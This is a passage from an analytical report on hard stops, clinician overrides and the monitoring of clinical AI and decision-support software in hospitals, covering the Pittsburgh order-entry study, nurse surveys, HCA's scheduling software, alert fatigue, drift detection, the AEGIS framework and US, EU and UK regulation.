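Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles on hard stops and found mostly favourable results. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, 11 of the 15 studies that measured the delivery of care found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. Hard stops did better in three of the four studies that compared them with soft stops, but none of the four compared how often each design led to patient harm. Some of the "hard stops" were only compulsory fields on a form, so the favourable results are weaker evidence for blocks that nobody can pass alone.

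Staff also found ways around the blocks. One hospital made doctors state the aim of chemotherapy before they could finish a standard note. The doctors did not record the aim any more often, and some avoided the standard note. In another study, researchers suspected that staff entered false data to stay below the threshold for a block. A false entry can mislead the next doctor who reads the record. Like the free-text workaround in Catalonia, it also hides the disagreement from the people who maintain the algorithm.

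Staff accepted hard stops more readily where the hospital had involved them in the design and responded quickly to complaints. One study suggested that its hard stop was popular because staff seldom saw it. These conditions are fairly hard to meet for a hospital that buys ready-made alerts, and they suggest a hard stop that works in one hospital may cause trouble in another.

### One ordering system in two children's hospitals

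The Pennsylvania trial blocked a single pair of drugs, but the order-entry system that the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced in October 2002 had rules that affected every order. The system came from Cerner, an American software company. The rules that caused trouble controlled when a doctor could order a drug, rather than scoring patients or recommending treatment, and staff could not override them.

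*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) examined deaths among very ill children transferred from other hospitals. In the 13 months before implementation, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). At the earlier rate, about 15 of those 548 would have died. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients, the odds of death were more than three times as high after implementation as before.

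A passage from their paper, quoted in *Studying technology use as social practice* (Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst, 2011), explains how the system could have contributed. Previously, an intensive-care doctor heard about the child by radio and ordered urgent drugs, which a nurse prepared before the ambulance arrived. With the new system, nobody could enter an order until the child was in the hospital and fully registered. Each order then often took about ten clicks and one or two minutes, compared with a few seconds on paper, so a child who needed 12 orders might wait 12 to 24 minutes while the doctor typed. At busy times the wireless network added a delay between clicks, and the screen sometimes seemed frozen.

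The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006) explains that a nurse then had to activate each order and the pharmacy had to process it before the nurse could collect the drug. Any of these checks could catch a mistake, and an earlier study at the same hospital had reported fewer injuries from drugs after it introduced the system. The same software may have made routine prescribing safer and emergencies more dangerous. Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst write that staff could not override its safety features "even when a child's life was at stake". The hospital later changed the rule against ordering before a child arrived.

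Seattle Children's Hospital installed the same product later, and its leaders worked with their counterparts in Pittsburgh to find out what had gone wrong there. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) report in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* that deaths in the Seattle hospital's intensive-care unit did not rise.

| | Pittsburgh | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Patients studied | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | 2,533 children in intensive care, 284 of them transferred |
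| Time studied after the change | 5 months | 13 months |
| Urgent drugs | All orders had to go through the software | Staff kept an emergency route outside the software |
| Deaths, all patients studied | Rose from 2.80% to 6.57% | Fell from 4.22% to 3.46% |
| Deaths, transferred patients | Rose from 2.80% to 6.57% | Fell from 9.6% to 6.29% |

The drops in mortality in Seattle could easily be due to chance. The percentages for transferred children imply only about 22 deaths in total, too few to detect a modest change in either direction, although a rise as steep as Pittsburgh's would have been hard to miss.

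The emergency route may not be the only reason for the difference, because Del Beccaro and colleagues describe several other precautions. The hospital prepared standard sets of orders, so that doctors had less to type, and urged doctors and nurses to keep speaking face to face. In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006) collected comments from seven experts and concluded that the two studies were "almost non-comparable", because the hospitals had introduced the system so differently and the researchers had used different methods.

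Even within Pittsburgh, comparing deaths before and after the change can't prove that the change caused the increase, as Han and colleagues accept. Anything else that happened in October 2002 might have contributed. The months after the change were mostly winter, although deaths were also higher than in the same five months of the previous year. The hospital had also switched everyone over in six days, so staff were treating critically ill children while still learning the software. A letter by Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, refers in its title to the new procedures that came with the system. If the new arrangements caused deaths, the figures can't separate the effect of the ban on early orders from the effects of the slow network or the hurried start.

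The same doubts apply to favourable results. Christopher Longhurst, who led a study at Stanford's children's hospital, told Stanford Medicine (2010) that order entry there was "statistically correlated with fewer patient deaths". That hospital was also a Cerner customer and had learned from the earlier installations, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety*. Researchers could have tested the effect more convincingly by introducing the system to wards in a random order and comparing wards with and without it in the same month.

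The argument for an emergency route doesn't depend much on the death rates, though. If a child in an ambulance needs a drug on arrival, a rule that no one can order it until a clerk has registered her will delay treatment. A hospital can see this from the sequence of steps, without waiting for mortality data.

### When overriding has a price

A nurse who is allowed to override an alert may still face extra paperwork or a worse appraisal for doing so. Black Book Research, a company that surveys users of health technology, polled 202 nurses in August 2026. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that only 38% felt safe overriding AI, 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 51% said that managers used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching.

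About half of the nurses had changed the order of care or the timing of their records to avoid a negative flag, and a similar share used workarounds to reduce alerts. A third were less willing to report near misses (mistakes that almost harmed a patient). If those answers are typical, hospitals that watch individual nurses closely may be losing the reports they need to find unsafe care.

The survey is too small and too vague to show how common penalties are. Even a random sample of 202 could easily be off by 7 percentage points, and nurses who dislike AI may have been keener to answer. A nurse who didn't feel "safe" overriding could have been worried about her patient rather than her job. The survey measured how nurses felt about overriding and didn't record whether anyone was punished for it, though fear can stop a nurse from overriding even if her hospital has never punished anyone.

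A hospital can penalise overrides without intending to. Suppose a nurse can accept a recommendation with one click but has to spend two minutes writing an explanation to reject it. If she rejects 15 in a shift, she loses half an hour. When she is behind with her patients, she has a reason to accept recommendations she doubts. Laws against retaliation would do little about this, since the hospital hasn't disciplined her.

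### HCA's scheduling software

Nurses can also lose control over shift planning. In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, an American policy research centre, published a study of AI in nursing that included Timpani, a scheduling program used at more than 130 hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare. El Financiero reports that HCA developed it with the data company Palantir. The program forecasts staffing needs 30 days ahead and assigns shifts based on that forecast and nurses' preferences.

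Nurses in the study said Timpani had scheduled them for six shifts in a row and on days they had asked to have off. They said it once left an intensive-care shift badly short of staff. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the study calls Luke, said nobody at his hospital could change a published schedule. A team in Nashville controlled it, and staff could reach that team only through the app.

HCA replied that nurse leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients need it. It also said that nurses get 98% of their shift preferences, across millions of shifts a year. Many nurses could still be unhappy, because 2% of five million preferences would be 100,000. The figure also doesn't measure whether shifts had enough staff. HCA and Luke contradict each other about who can change a schedule, unless his managers had a power that he didn't know about. In that case Luke was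 wrong about the rules, but he still had no practical way to get a dangerous schedule changed.

The study's evidence comes from eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states, held between April and June, and a September workshop with about 60 nurses. All of them belonged to National Nurses United, which has protested against HCA's partnership with Palantir. HCA said that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable measure of the software. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how common these experiences are. AI Now also has a point of view, and in *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* it calls its health research "action-oriented". The nurses' accounts are good evidence of what can go wrong. HCA could answer them best by publishing how often its local managers change a schedule and how long it takes.

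Luke's complaint may not be unique. In an older survey reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses whose hospitals used automated systems to predict patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgment. Being unable to change a score is less serious than being unable to act against it. A nurse can ignore a low risk score and watch the patient closely, but she has much less freedom to do so if the hospital also uses the score to decide how many nurses her ward gets.

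### Freedom that nobody uses

Practitioners often accept wrong advice even when they can override it without penalty, as even very experienced radiologists did in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. A rule protecting overrides would not have helped, because the radiologists didn't know they needed to override.

Explanations may not help much either. In the 2023 study that Mia Bonta cited, a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses worse. Some of the clinicians also saw images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model, but the images did not clearly reduce the damage. This weakens the hope that practitioners will catch errors once they can see how the software reached its answer. An explanation can reveal that a model relied on the wrong thing, but only to someone who has time to study it and some reason to be suspicious.

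Experiments like these probably exaggerate some dangers and understate others. Participants can't examine the patient or ask a colleague. But they usually have only one task, while a nurse on a ward may be looking after several patients when the output appears. She would probably question it less, though an experiment would have to vary the time available to show how much less.

In ordinary use, practitioners can also come to rely on software to warn them. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review in the *Making Healthcare Safer IV* series for the American government's health research agency, lists overdependence on alerts among the unintended effects of these systems. A doctor who is used to warnings about dangerous combinations may assume that a combination is safe if no warning appears. The review also found moderately strong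 evidence that the software reduces medication errors overall. But studies generally measured the benefits and harms in different places, so it is hard to say how much the harms reduce the benefits.

A hospital can roughly check whether its staff rely too much on an algorithm by comparing how often they override it with how often it is wrong. Suppose 10% of its recommendations are wrong and staff override only 1%. Even if every override is correct, nine out of ten errors go uncorrected. A very low override rate is reassuring only if the hospital has separately checked that the algorithm is almost always right.

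### What makes an override usable

The case of the man on the surgical ward shows what a practitioner needs. His pulse was fast two days after his hip operation, probably because of pain. Suppose the software recommends antibiotics and the doctor on call doubts the recommendation.

She first needs an override that works before the delay can hurt the patient. Waiting half an hour for a senior colleague's agreement may be acceptable here, because the man is stable and she can examine him in the meantime, but it would be too long for a child who needs a drug on arrival. For emergencies, the hospital could let the doctor act at once and explain afterwards, or keep a route outside the software, as Seattle did. It should also keep blocked orders visible until somebody deals with them, since the patients in the Pennsylvania trial waited far longer than a phone call takes.

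She also needs information that could show the output is wrong. If the screen shows that the pulse contributed most to his score, she can connect it with the missed painkillers. But her independent knowledge matters more than the software's explanation, because she could read the explanation and still believe a wrong answer. Here the nurse has the vital information, so the hospital should make it easy for the nurse to reach her.

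Someone on duty must have the authority to decide. A policy that lets "clinical leaders" override an output is not enough if the nurse doesn't know who they are at three in the morning. Naming the person who can decide is also the simplest way to resolve a dispute like the one between Luke and HCA. If every schedule listed the name and phone number of a local manager who could change it, nurses would not have to guess whether anyone could.

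Finally, the hospital must accept that a reasonable override will sometimes turn out badly. If the man does have sepsis, reviewers should ask whether a careful doctor with the same information might have waited, not just whether she was wrong. They should be equally willing to question a doctor who followed an obviously mistaken output. Otherwise, obeying the algorithm will always be the safest choice for a doctor's career.

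Ranking staff by how often they override an algorithm would be a poor way to find bad judgment. A nurse on a kidney ward may reject 60% of sepsis alerts because dialysis triggers them, while a colleague on another ward rejects 20%, yet the first nurse may well be more careful. Reviewers would learn more from reading a sample of each nurse's decisions, including some where she followed the algorithm.

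### Whether easy overrides become a habit

A serious objection is that staff will click through anything if clicking is easy. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, told the Indianapolis Business Journal in *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* that it was hard to tell when an alert was accurate "because there are so many false alarms". A block would at least force someone in her position to stop.

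Overriding out of habit is harder to demonstrate than the objection implies. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts because there are too many or they are irrelevant. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one reported how it measured alert fatigue, which was by counting alerts. High override rates don't prove fatigue either, because the alerts may be bad.

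Ray and colleagues suggest checking whether staff override some types of alert more than others. If staff override every type at about the same high rate, they have probably stopped reading the alerts. In one study they discuss, the rates varied a lot. Doctors were most often wrong when they overrode warnings about drug interactions, but these were not the warnings they overrode most. The doctors may have misjudged the danger, or the design of the warnings may not have made it clear. Showing fewer warnings would not fix either problem and could remove some that mattered.

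They recommend measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of alerts that staff answer appropriately. If a ward answers an alert appropriately 80% of the time in its first month and 55% of the time from the sixth month onwards, staff have probably become used to it. If the figure was 55% from the start, the hospital should look for a fault in the alert or the training.

Making an override harder does not reliably stop clinicians from overriding out of habit. In the Pennsylvania trial, the near hard stop worked best in its first three months, and then the share of desired responses steadily declined. Clinicians apparently got used to the block, even though they could pass it only by calling a pharmacist or giving a particular reason. It still did better than phone calls at the end, so the extra effort had some value.

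Alerts that don't interrupt staff are an alternative, but the evidence for them is weaker. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found positive results in every study of these alerts it reviewed, but none was a randomised trial. Only interruptive alerts had support from trials. Moving every warning to the side of the screen can't entirely solve the problem, because staff may not notice the few that should stop them.

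The objection is strongest for the few warnings that are almost always right and concern serious harm, like the one about isotretinoin in pregnancy. Requiring a second person to agree to an override is worth the delay for those warnings, provided there is a route for emergencies. But making a usually wrong alert harder to dismiss mostly punishes staff for the designer's mistakes. The hospital should first remove the false alarms, then check whether staff still dismiss the true ones.

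## Who should monitor algorithms, nationally and locally

To check whether staff dismiss true alerts, someone has to read patients' records, look for cases the algorithm missed and compare this year's results with last year's, because counting clicks is not enough. Marabelli, Newell and Page called for constant supervision, but neither a hospital nor a national body can provide it alone. A hospital often has too few cases to measure performance precisely, and a national average may hide a hospital where the algorithm is failing.

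### What monitoring has to detect

Regulators have mostly relied on people to report incidents. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, collects these reports in a database. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and judged the system insufficient for assessing whether the devices were safe and effective (cited in *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026). A gradual loss of accuracy does not count as an adverse event, so it never enters the database. If a sepsis alert goes from catching 80% of true cases to catching 70%, each extra missed case looks like an ordinary late diagnosis.

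Such a fall is often due to drift. Farhad Abtahi, who worked on *AEGIS*, told the Greek news site Newsbeast (2026) that most AI medical devices are "locked" after approval and do not learn from new data. A locked model can still drift because the hospital around it changes. *AI/ML Model Updating for Patient Safety in Healthcare* lists new record systems and changes in how hospitals code diseases among the causes. The performance of an algorithm that relies on outside software can also drift when the tools or the underlying model change, according to *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026).

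Sometimes the data look normal but no longer mean the same thing. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so a model trained on their records may treat the order itself as a warning sign. Suppose a hospital then starts testing lactate in every emergency patient over 65. The order no longer indicates that a doctor suspects sepsis, and the alert starts firing for healthier people. The algorithm hasn't changed, so a monitor who watches only the software would miss the cause.

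Monitoring has to compare groups of patients. A sensitivity of 80% across 1,000 cases could combine 82% for 900 patients with 62% for the other 100. It also has to look for harm both when staff followed an output and when they overrode it. Harm from following an output is easier to overlook because there is no entry in the override log to investigate.

### Too few cases, or too many hospitals

Suppose a sepsis alert's true sensitivity is 80%. How closely a hospital can estimate that depends on the number of sepsis cases it reviews:

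margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of cases).

| Cases reviewed | Margin of error | Likely range of results |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 points | 64% to 96% |
| 100 | 8 points | 72% to 88% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 77.5% to 82.5% |

A hospital with 25 sepsis cases could still notice a large drop in the alert's sensitivity. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 50%, the alert would catch only 12 or 13 cases instead of 20, a difference that would almost never occur by chance. But if it fell to 70%, the alert would catch 17 or 18, which could easily be chance. The two small hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues averaged about nine sepsis cases a month each, so one of them would need nearly a year to collect 100, and patients might be at risk for most of that time.

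Differences between groups are even harder to detect. If 10 of a hospital's 100 cases involve patients from an ethnic minority, the margin of error for that group is about 25 percentage points. Obermeyer and colleagues used data from nearly 50,000 patients to find the racial bias in the cost-based score.

Pooling cases solves this problem but can hide a failure at a single hospital. If ten hospitals have 100 cases each, and the alert has a sensitivity of 80% in nine of them and 50% in the tenth, the pooled sensitivity is 77%. The alert misses 50 cases at the tenth hospital instead of 20, but the national body sees a drop of only three points, barely more than the margin of error. It could not tell from the pooled figure whether one hospital had a serious problem or all ten had a slight one.

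*Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model* found that the intensive-care model had an AUROC of 0.804 to 0.864 in American and Austrian groups of patients, but 0.753 in South Korea and 0.698 in China. Retraining raised the two Asian results by 0.066 and 0.076. A single average across all the groups would have hidden the weaker results and the chance to improve them.

The national body should therefore keep each hospital's results separate as well as pooling them. But it can't simply order every hospital with a poor result to switch the algorithm off. If the algorithm's true sensitivity were 80% at each of 200 hospitals, about five would fall below the likely range by chance. Someone at each of the five would have to read the records to find out whether anything was wrong.

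### How many hospitals test their algorithms

The best national figures come from a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. According to the California Legislature, 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those used models from the company that supplied their record system. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed the same survey and found that 61% of the hospitals using models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

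Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they built them themselves, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. The least tested models are therefore probably those that independent hospitals with little money buy from vendors. These hospitals also tend to have the fewest cases. The Digital Medicine Society, an American non-profit, writes that smaller and poorer settings are "often left to figure it out on their own".

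The survey relied on hospitals' own answers, and a hospital that checked a model once before switching it on could count as having tested it. The share that regularly repeat local validation is therefore probably below 61%. Practice may also have changed since 2023.

### What an override log can reveal

An override log is attractive because staff produce it while they work. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the company Altitude, argues that hospitals should learn from overrides instead of treating them as failures to obey. The paper divides overrides by cause. Its main example is a practitioner declining to start a heart-failure drug that software recommends.

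| Cause of the override | Example | What may need to change |
|---|---|---|
| Information missing from the record | The patient says she has stopped taking her medicine | The algorithm's inputs |
| Disagreement about the same information | The doctor thinks the patient's potassium is too high | The recommendation |
| Lack of time or staff | The doctor will discuss the drug next week | The timing or staffing |
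| A local rule | The clinic requires a heart specialist's approval | The local rule, or the algorithm's record of it |
| Lack of skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug | Training and support |

The software can't detect which cause applies, because staff do not label their overrides this way. Payment can also affect how often doctors override. Under a contract that pays for each visit, sending the patient to a specialist earns fees and spares the first doctor a risk. A rise in overrides might then be due more to the contract than to the drug. The bonus that Catalan doctors could lose discourages overrides instead.

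Habit also distorts the log. Singh and colleagues describe a practitioner who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking about them. Each acceptance looks like an endorsement but gives almost no information about whether the recommendation was good.

The danger grows if the software adjusts itself to fit the log. Suppose 35 of 50 practitioners decline a good drug because they have never prescribed it. A program that only counts their decisions will stop recommending the drug. The log will then show fewer overrides, because staff can't override a recommendation they never see, but patients will go without the drug. Monitors therefore need to track which recommendations have disappeared as well as which ones staff reject.

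Singh and colleagues propose giving more weight to practitioners with greater skill in the relevant area. They set

weight = b₀ + b₁ × skill,

where skill runs from 0 to 1. In a simplified version, suppose the 35 who decline have a skill of 0.2 and the 15 who accept have a skill of 0.9. If b₀ is 0.1 and b₁ is 0.9, the 15 acceptances outweigh the 35 overrides by about 13.7 to 9.8. But if both numbers are 0.5, the overrides win by 21 to 14.3. The method could therefore keep or drop the same good drug depending on two numbers that somebody has to choose.

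Estimating skill is also partly circular. The method rates practitioners as more skilled when their decisions match the program's predictions, so it may give little weight to a good doctor who has noticed a real fault. Singh and colleagues recognise this problem and would check the program against patients' outcomes. They also warn that skilled practitioners can share a bias, and that comparing outcomes fairly requires careful statistics. They have not yet published a test of the method.

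A simpler and more promising use of the log is to compare the same ward before and after a change, which removes many of the differences between practitioners. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software that records every input, output, time, model version and practitioner response. If someone rates an output badly, they get a fixed list of questions about why. With those records, a hospital could see whether complaints began on the day it installed a new version.

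Staff feedback arrives irregularly and concerns different patients each time. For that reason, each new version of the agent in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) is also run on a fixed set of cases before release. A hospital could do the same with a sepsis alert, using the log to decide what to investigate and a fixed set of records to measure what has changed.

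### Tracing overrides without exposing staff

An override log is least reliable where staff are afraid to disagree openly. But an anonymous log makes it hard to investigate a patient's death or to notice that one doctor keeps dismissing correct alerts.

The Right to Override Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would lean towards protecting staff by restricting identifiable override data. It would also require employers to accept feedback about outputs that need frequent overriding, and to review that feedback for patterns. Those two aims can conflict in a small hospital. If only two doctors cover the wards at night, a chart of night-time overrides would effectively identify them, so the bill would probably stop the hospital from sharing it. Hospitals with few cases would therefore be less free than larger ones to share what they know.

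The weighting method conflicts with this protection more directly. It requires a skill score for each practitioner in each area of medicine, and Singh and colleagues expect supervisors to use a more detailed version of those scores. Nurses would have good reason to fear that managers would use the scores in appraisals, even if the scores improved the recommendations.

A hospital could replace staff names with codes and give the key to a small safety team outside the line of management. Managers would see totals for large groups. The team could look up a name only after serious harm to a patient, or when a review of records had found several dangerous decisions by the same person. It should examine dangerous decisions in the same way whether the person followed the algorithm or overrode it. Staff would still have to trust the team, and including a union representative might help.

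This arrangement is somewhat less safe, because a doctor whose bad overrides happen to cause no serious harm may escape notice for longer. That risk seems worth accepting if it means doctors record their overrides honestly, though no trial has compared the two approaches. National bodies rarely need names. They need the hospital, the software version, the date and the patients' outcomes to see that an alert fails after a particular update.

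### Who has to monitor now

Most existing duties fall on manufacturers. More than 1,400 AI devices have FDA clearance or authorisation. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer describes in advance how it may change a device and how it will test each change. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposal for governing clinical AI, notes that in guidance from 2025 the FDA also expects manufacturers to monitor performance and check for bias between groups. Such guidance is not legally binding, and it covers only software that the FDA regulates as a device.

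In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry-led group, published a checklist for American hospitals that is not legally binding. One of its seven elements is continued monitoring of quality after a hospital starts using a tool. Another is voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events, which would let hospitals learn from each other's failures without revealing where they happened.

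California has gone further on bias with SB 503, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers and the hospitals and clinics that use their systems must make reasonable efforts to identify AI systems with a known or foreseeable risk of biased impacts. Hospitals "shall regularly monitor" those systems and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk (GovBuddy, *SB 503*, 2026). Developers must give hospitals a summary of the training data, the results of their evaluation and advice on monitoring.

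The law does not define "regularly", and it defines a biased impact as harm linked to a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, so a sepsis alert that became equally bad for everyone would not count. Senator Akilah Weber Pierson, who wrote the bill, cites the study by Obermeyer and colleagues in her office's *SB 503* fact sheet. Few hospitals have enough patients to detect a bias like the one in that study, and the law does not require them to pool data.

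Legislators also removed most of the outside checks. An earlier version of the California Legislature's *SB 503* (2025) would have made developers hire independent auditors from 2030 and publish a summary of the results. By September 2025 the bill instead required developers and hospitals to report to the state's public health department, according to the California Legislature. GovBuddy's summary still mentions annual reports, but the signed text requires neither the audits nor the reports, so a hospital could find and correct a serious bias without telling anyone.

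European Union medical-device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. Article 72 of the AI Act adds monitoring duties for providers of high-risk systems. Article 26 requires a hospital that has reason to think a system presents a risk to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. This is the clearest provision in these laws on who may stop an algorithm, but it does not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

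European regulators also have trouble finding the products they are supposed to monitor. Newsbeast describes a study of 1,546 medical software entries in the EU's device database. The researchers identified 386 products with AI functions, but they could tell from the database that a product used AI in only 28 cases and had to search elsewhere for the rest.

Britain is still writing its rules for monitoring medical AI. In September 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations from a national commission on AI in healthcare. Law firm Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) lists continuous monitoring after sale and stronger enforcement powers among them. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, tests new forms of regulation through its AI Airlock programme and is devoting the programme's next phase to monitoring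 devices in use. *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026), a Portuguese-language news report, says the government promised a draft plan by the end of 2026 and a full one by spring 2027. Until that plan becomes law, the recommendations create no new duty for hospitals.

### Four decisions and an alarm

Telling a manufacturer to monitor its model leaves open how much worse the model may get before someone has to act. AEGIS, which researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, sets explicit rules for this. It assesses each new version of a model separately from the version already in use.

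The new version takes a test on a fixed set of patients whose records never enter its training data. In the sepsis example from the March preprint, Afdideh and colleagues apply these rules in order:

- **Reject** the new version if its sensitivity is below 65%.
- Send it for **clinical review** if it only just passes, or if its sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version.
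- Give it **conditional approval**, with extra monitoring, if between 30% and 70% of the tracked inputs have changed noticeably or there is a concern about fairness.
- Otherwise, **approve** it.

The separate alarm covers the version already used on patients. It sounds if that version's sensitivity falls below 65% on newly arrived patients, if it does clearly worse on them than on the fixed test, or if more than 90% of its inputs change. If the alarm sounds when a good new version is available, the hospital has a reason to replace the old one quickly. The worst case is an alarm when the new version has been rejected, because the hospital then has no safe version to switch to.

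The researchers tried the rules on old intensive-care records, adding distorted data to provoke each decision.

| Version | Data added | Sensitivity | Decision on new version | Alarm for version in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Patients from one hospital | 72.3% to 75.3% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half the patients from a second hospital | 80.9% | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Patients from the first hospital | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
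| 8 | 100 patients with extreme distortions | 69.7% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Patients from the first hospital | 82.4% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | Reject | Yes |

Version 8's sensitivity was 2.6 points below the first approved version's, so under the stated rules it should have gone to clinical review, as version 7 did for a smaller drop. The thresholds also leave a gap, because a change in 80% of the inputs would trigger neither conditional approval nor the alarm. Afdideh and colleagues stress that their thresholds are illustrative, but these slips show why people should check the rules as well as the model.

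Checking performance against a small margin also requires many cases. The fixed test had 4,067 patients, and about 360 of them had sepsis if it was as common as in the first training data. Version 7's drop of 2.1 points would then be seven or eight patients. The researchers recommend ranges instead of single figures for samples of fewer than about 500 patients, which would apply to many hospitals.

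A second trial, on software that outlines brain tumours in scans, gives a better reason for keeping a fixed test, because results from the newest patients alone would have suggested that the software was improving. As the researchers added scans taken before surgery, the software's score for matching experts' outlines rose from 0.892 to 0.931 on the new scans, where 1 is a perfect match. But its score fell from 0.742 to 0.707 on the fixed set of scans taken after treatment, so AEGIS rejected the later versions.

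Neither trial involved patients in a working hospital, and the researchers did not measure how much staff time the system would need. The framework also does not use overrides. It supports decisions that manufacturers and regulators remain responsible for, so it includes no guidance for wards on what to do when an alert starts going wrong overnight.

### A cluster of overrides in one hospital

Suppose a hospital's sepsis alert fired 200 times in March, and staff overrode 80 of the alerts. In April it fired 300 times, and staff overrode 210. The override rate rose from 40% to 70%, far too large an increase to be chance.

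The hospital's own safety team should investigate first, because it can read the records and ask the nurses. The team needs a doctor and a nurse who use the alert, and someone who understands the software. The Right to Override Act would require its committee to meet only once a quarter, which is too slow for an investigation, so a smaller group should be able to start the same day.

The team reads the patient records for 30 overridden alerts, 30 alerts that staff followed and a sample of patients who had no alert. Staff were right to override 27 of the 30 alerts. But 12 of the alerts they followed were also false, and three of those patients received antibiotics they didn't need. Most of the false alarms came from the emergency department, which began testing lactate in everyone over 65 on 1 April. The team could tell from the log where to look, but it needed the records to find the cause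 and the unnecessary treatment.

A senior clinician on duty should have the authority to suspend the alert without waiting for the vendor. But switching it off can also harm patients. If it still catches 16 of the hospital's 20 sepsis cases a month, and staff would notice only 10 of those 16 without it, suspending it everywhere would delay treatment for about six patients a month. The hospital might do better to silence it only in the emergency department, have nurses there calculate NEWS2 instead, and leave it running on the wards. If the software were placing dangerous drug orders by itself, the clinician should stop it everywhere immediately.

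Restarting an algorithm should require more people than stopping it. The vendor or the hospital changes how the model treats lactate orders, and the team then runs the new version on recent patients before anyone sees its alerts. One hospital can't suspend a shared rule such as the British liver scheme, because the order of the whole national list depends on it. The hospital should instead be able to demand an urgent review from NHS Blood and Transplant, which removed a faulty software change in 2019.

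The vendor is best placed to warn other hospitals, since it knows who uses the same version, but it also has a commercial reason to call the fault local. The hospital should therefore report the problem to the national regulator as well, and the regulator should make sure other hospitals are warned. In the United States, a hospital that has found extra false alarms but no serious injury may have no clear duty to tell anyone. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), the result of a workshop, proposes a similar division of work, in which hospitals run the monitoring, regulators set expectations and developers provide the technical connections. It also suggests registries that follow a system across many hospitals.

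A warning should describe the cause precisely enough for others to act on it. A small hospital with 25 sepsis cases can't measure whether its alert has become slightly worse, but it can find out in an afternoon whether it has changed its rules for ordering lactate.
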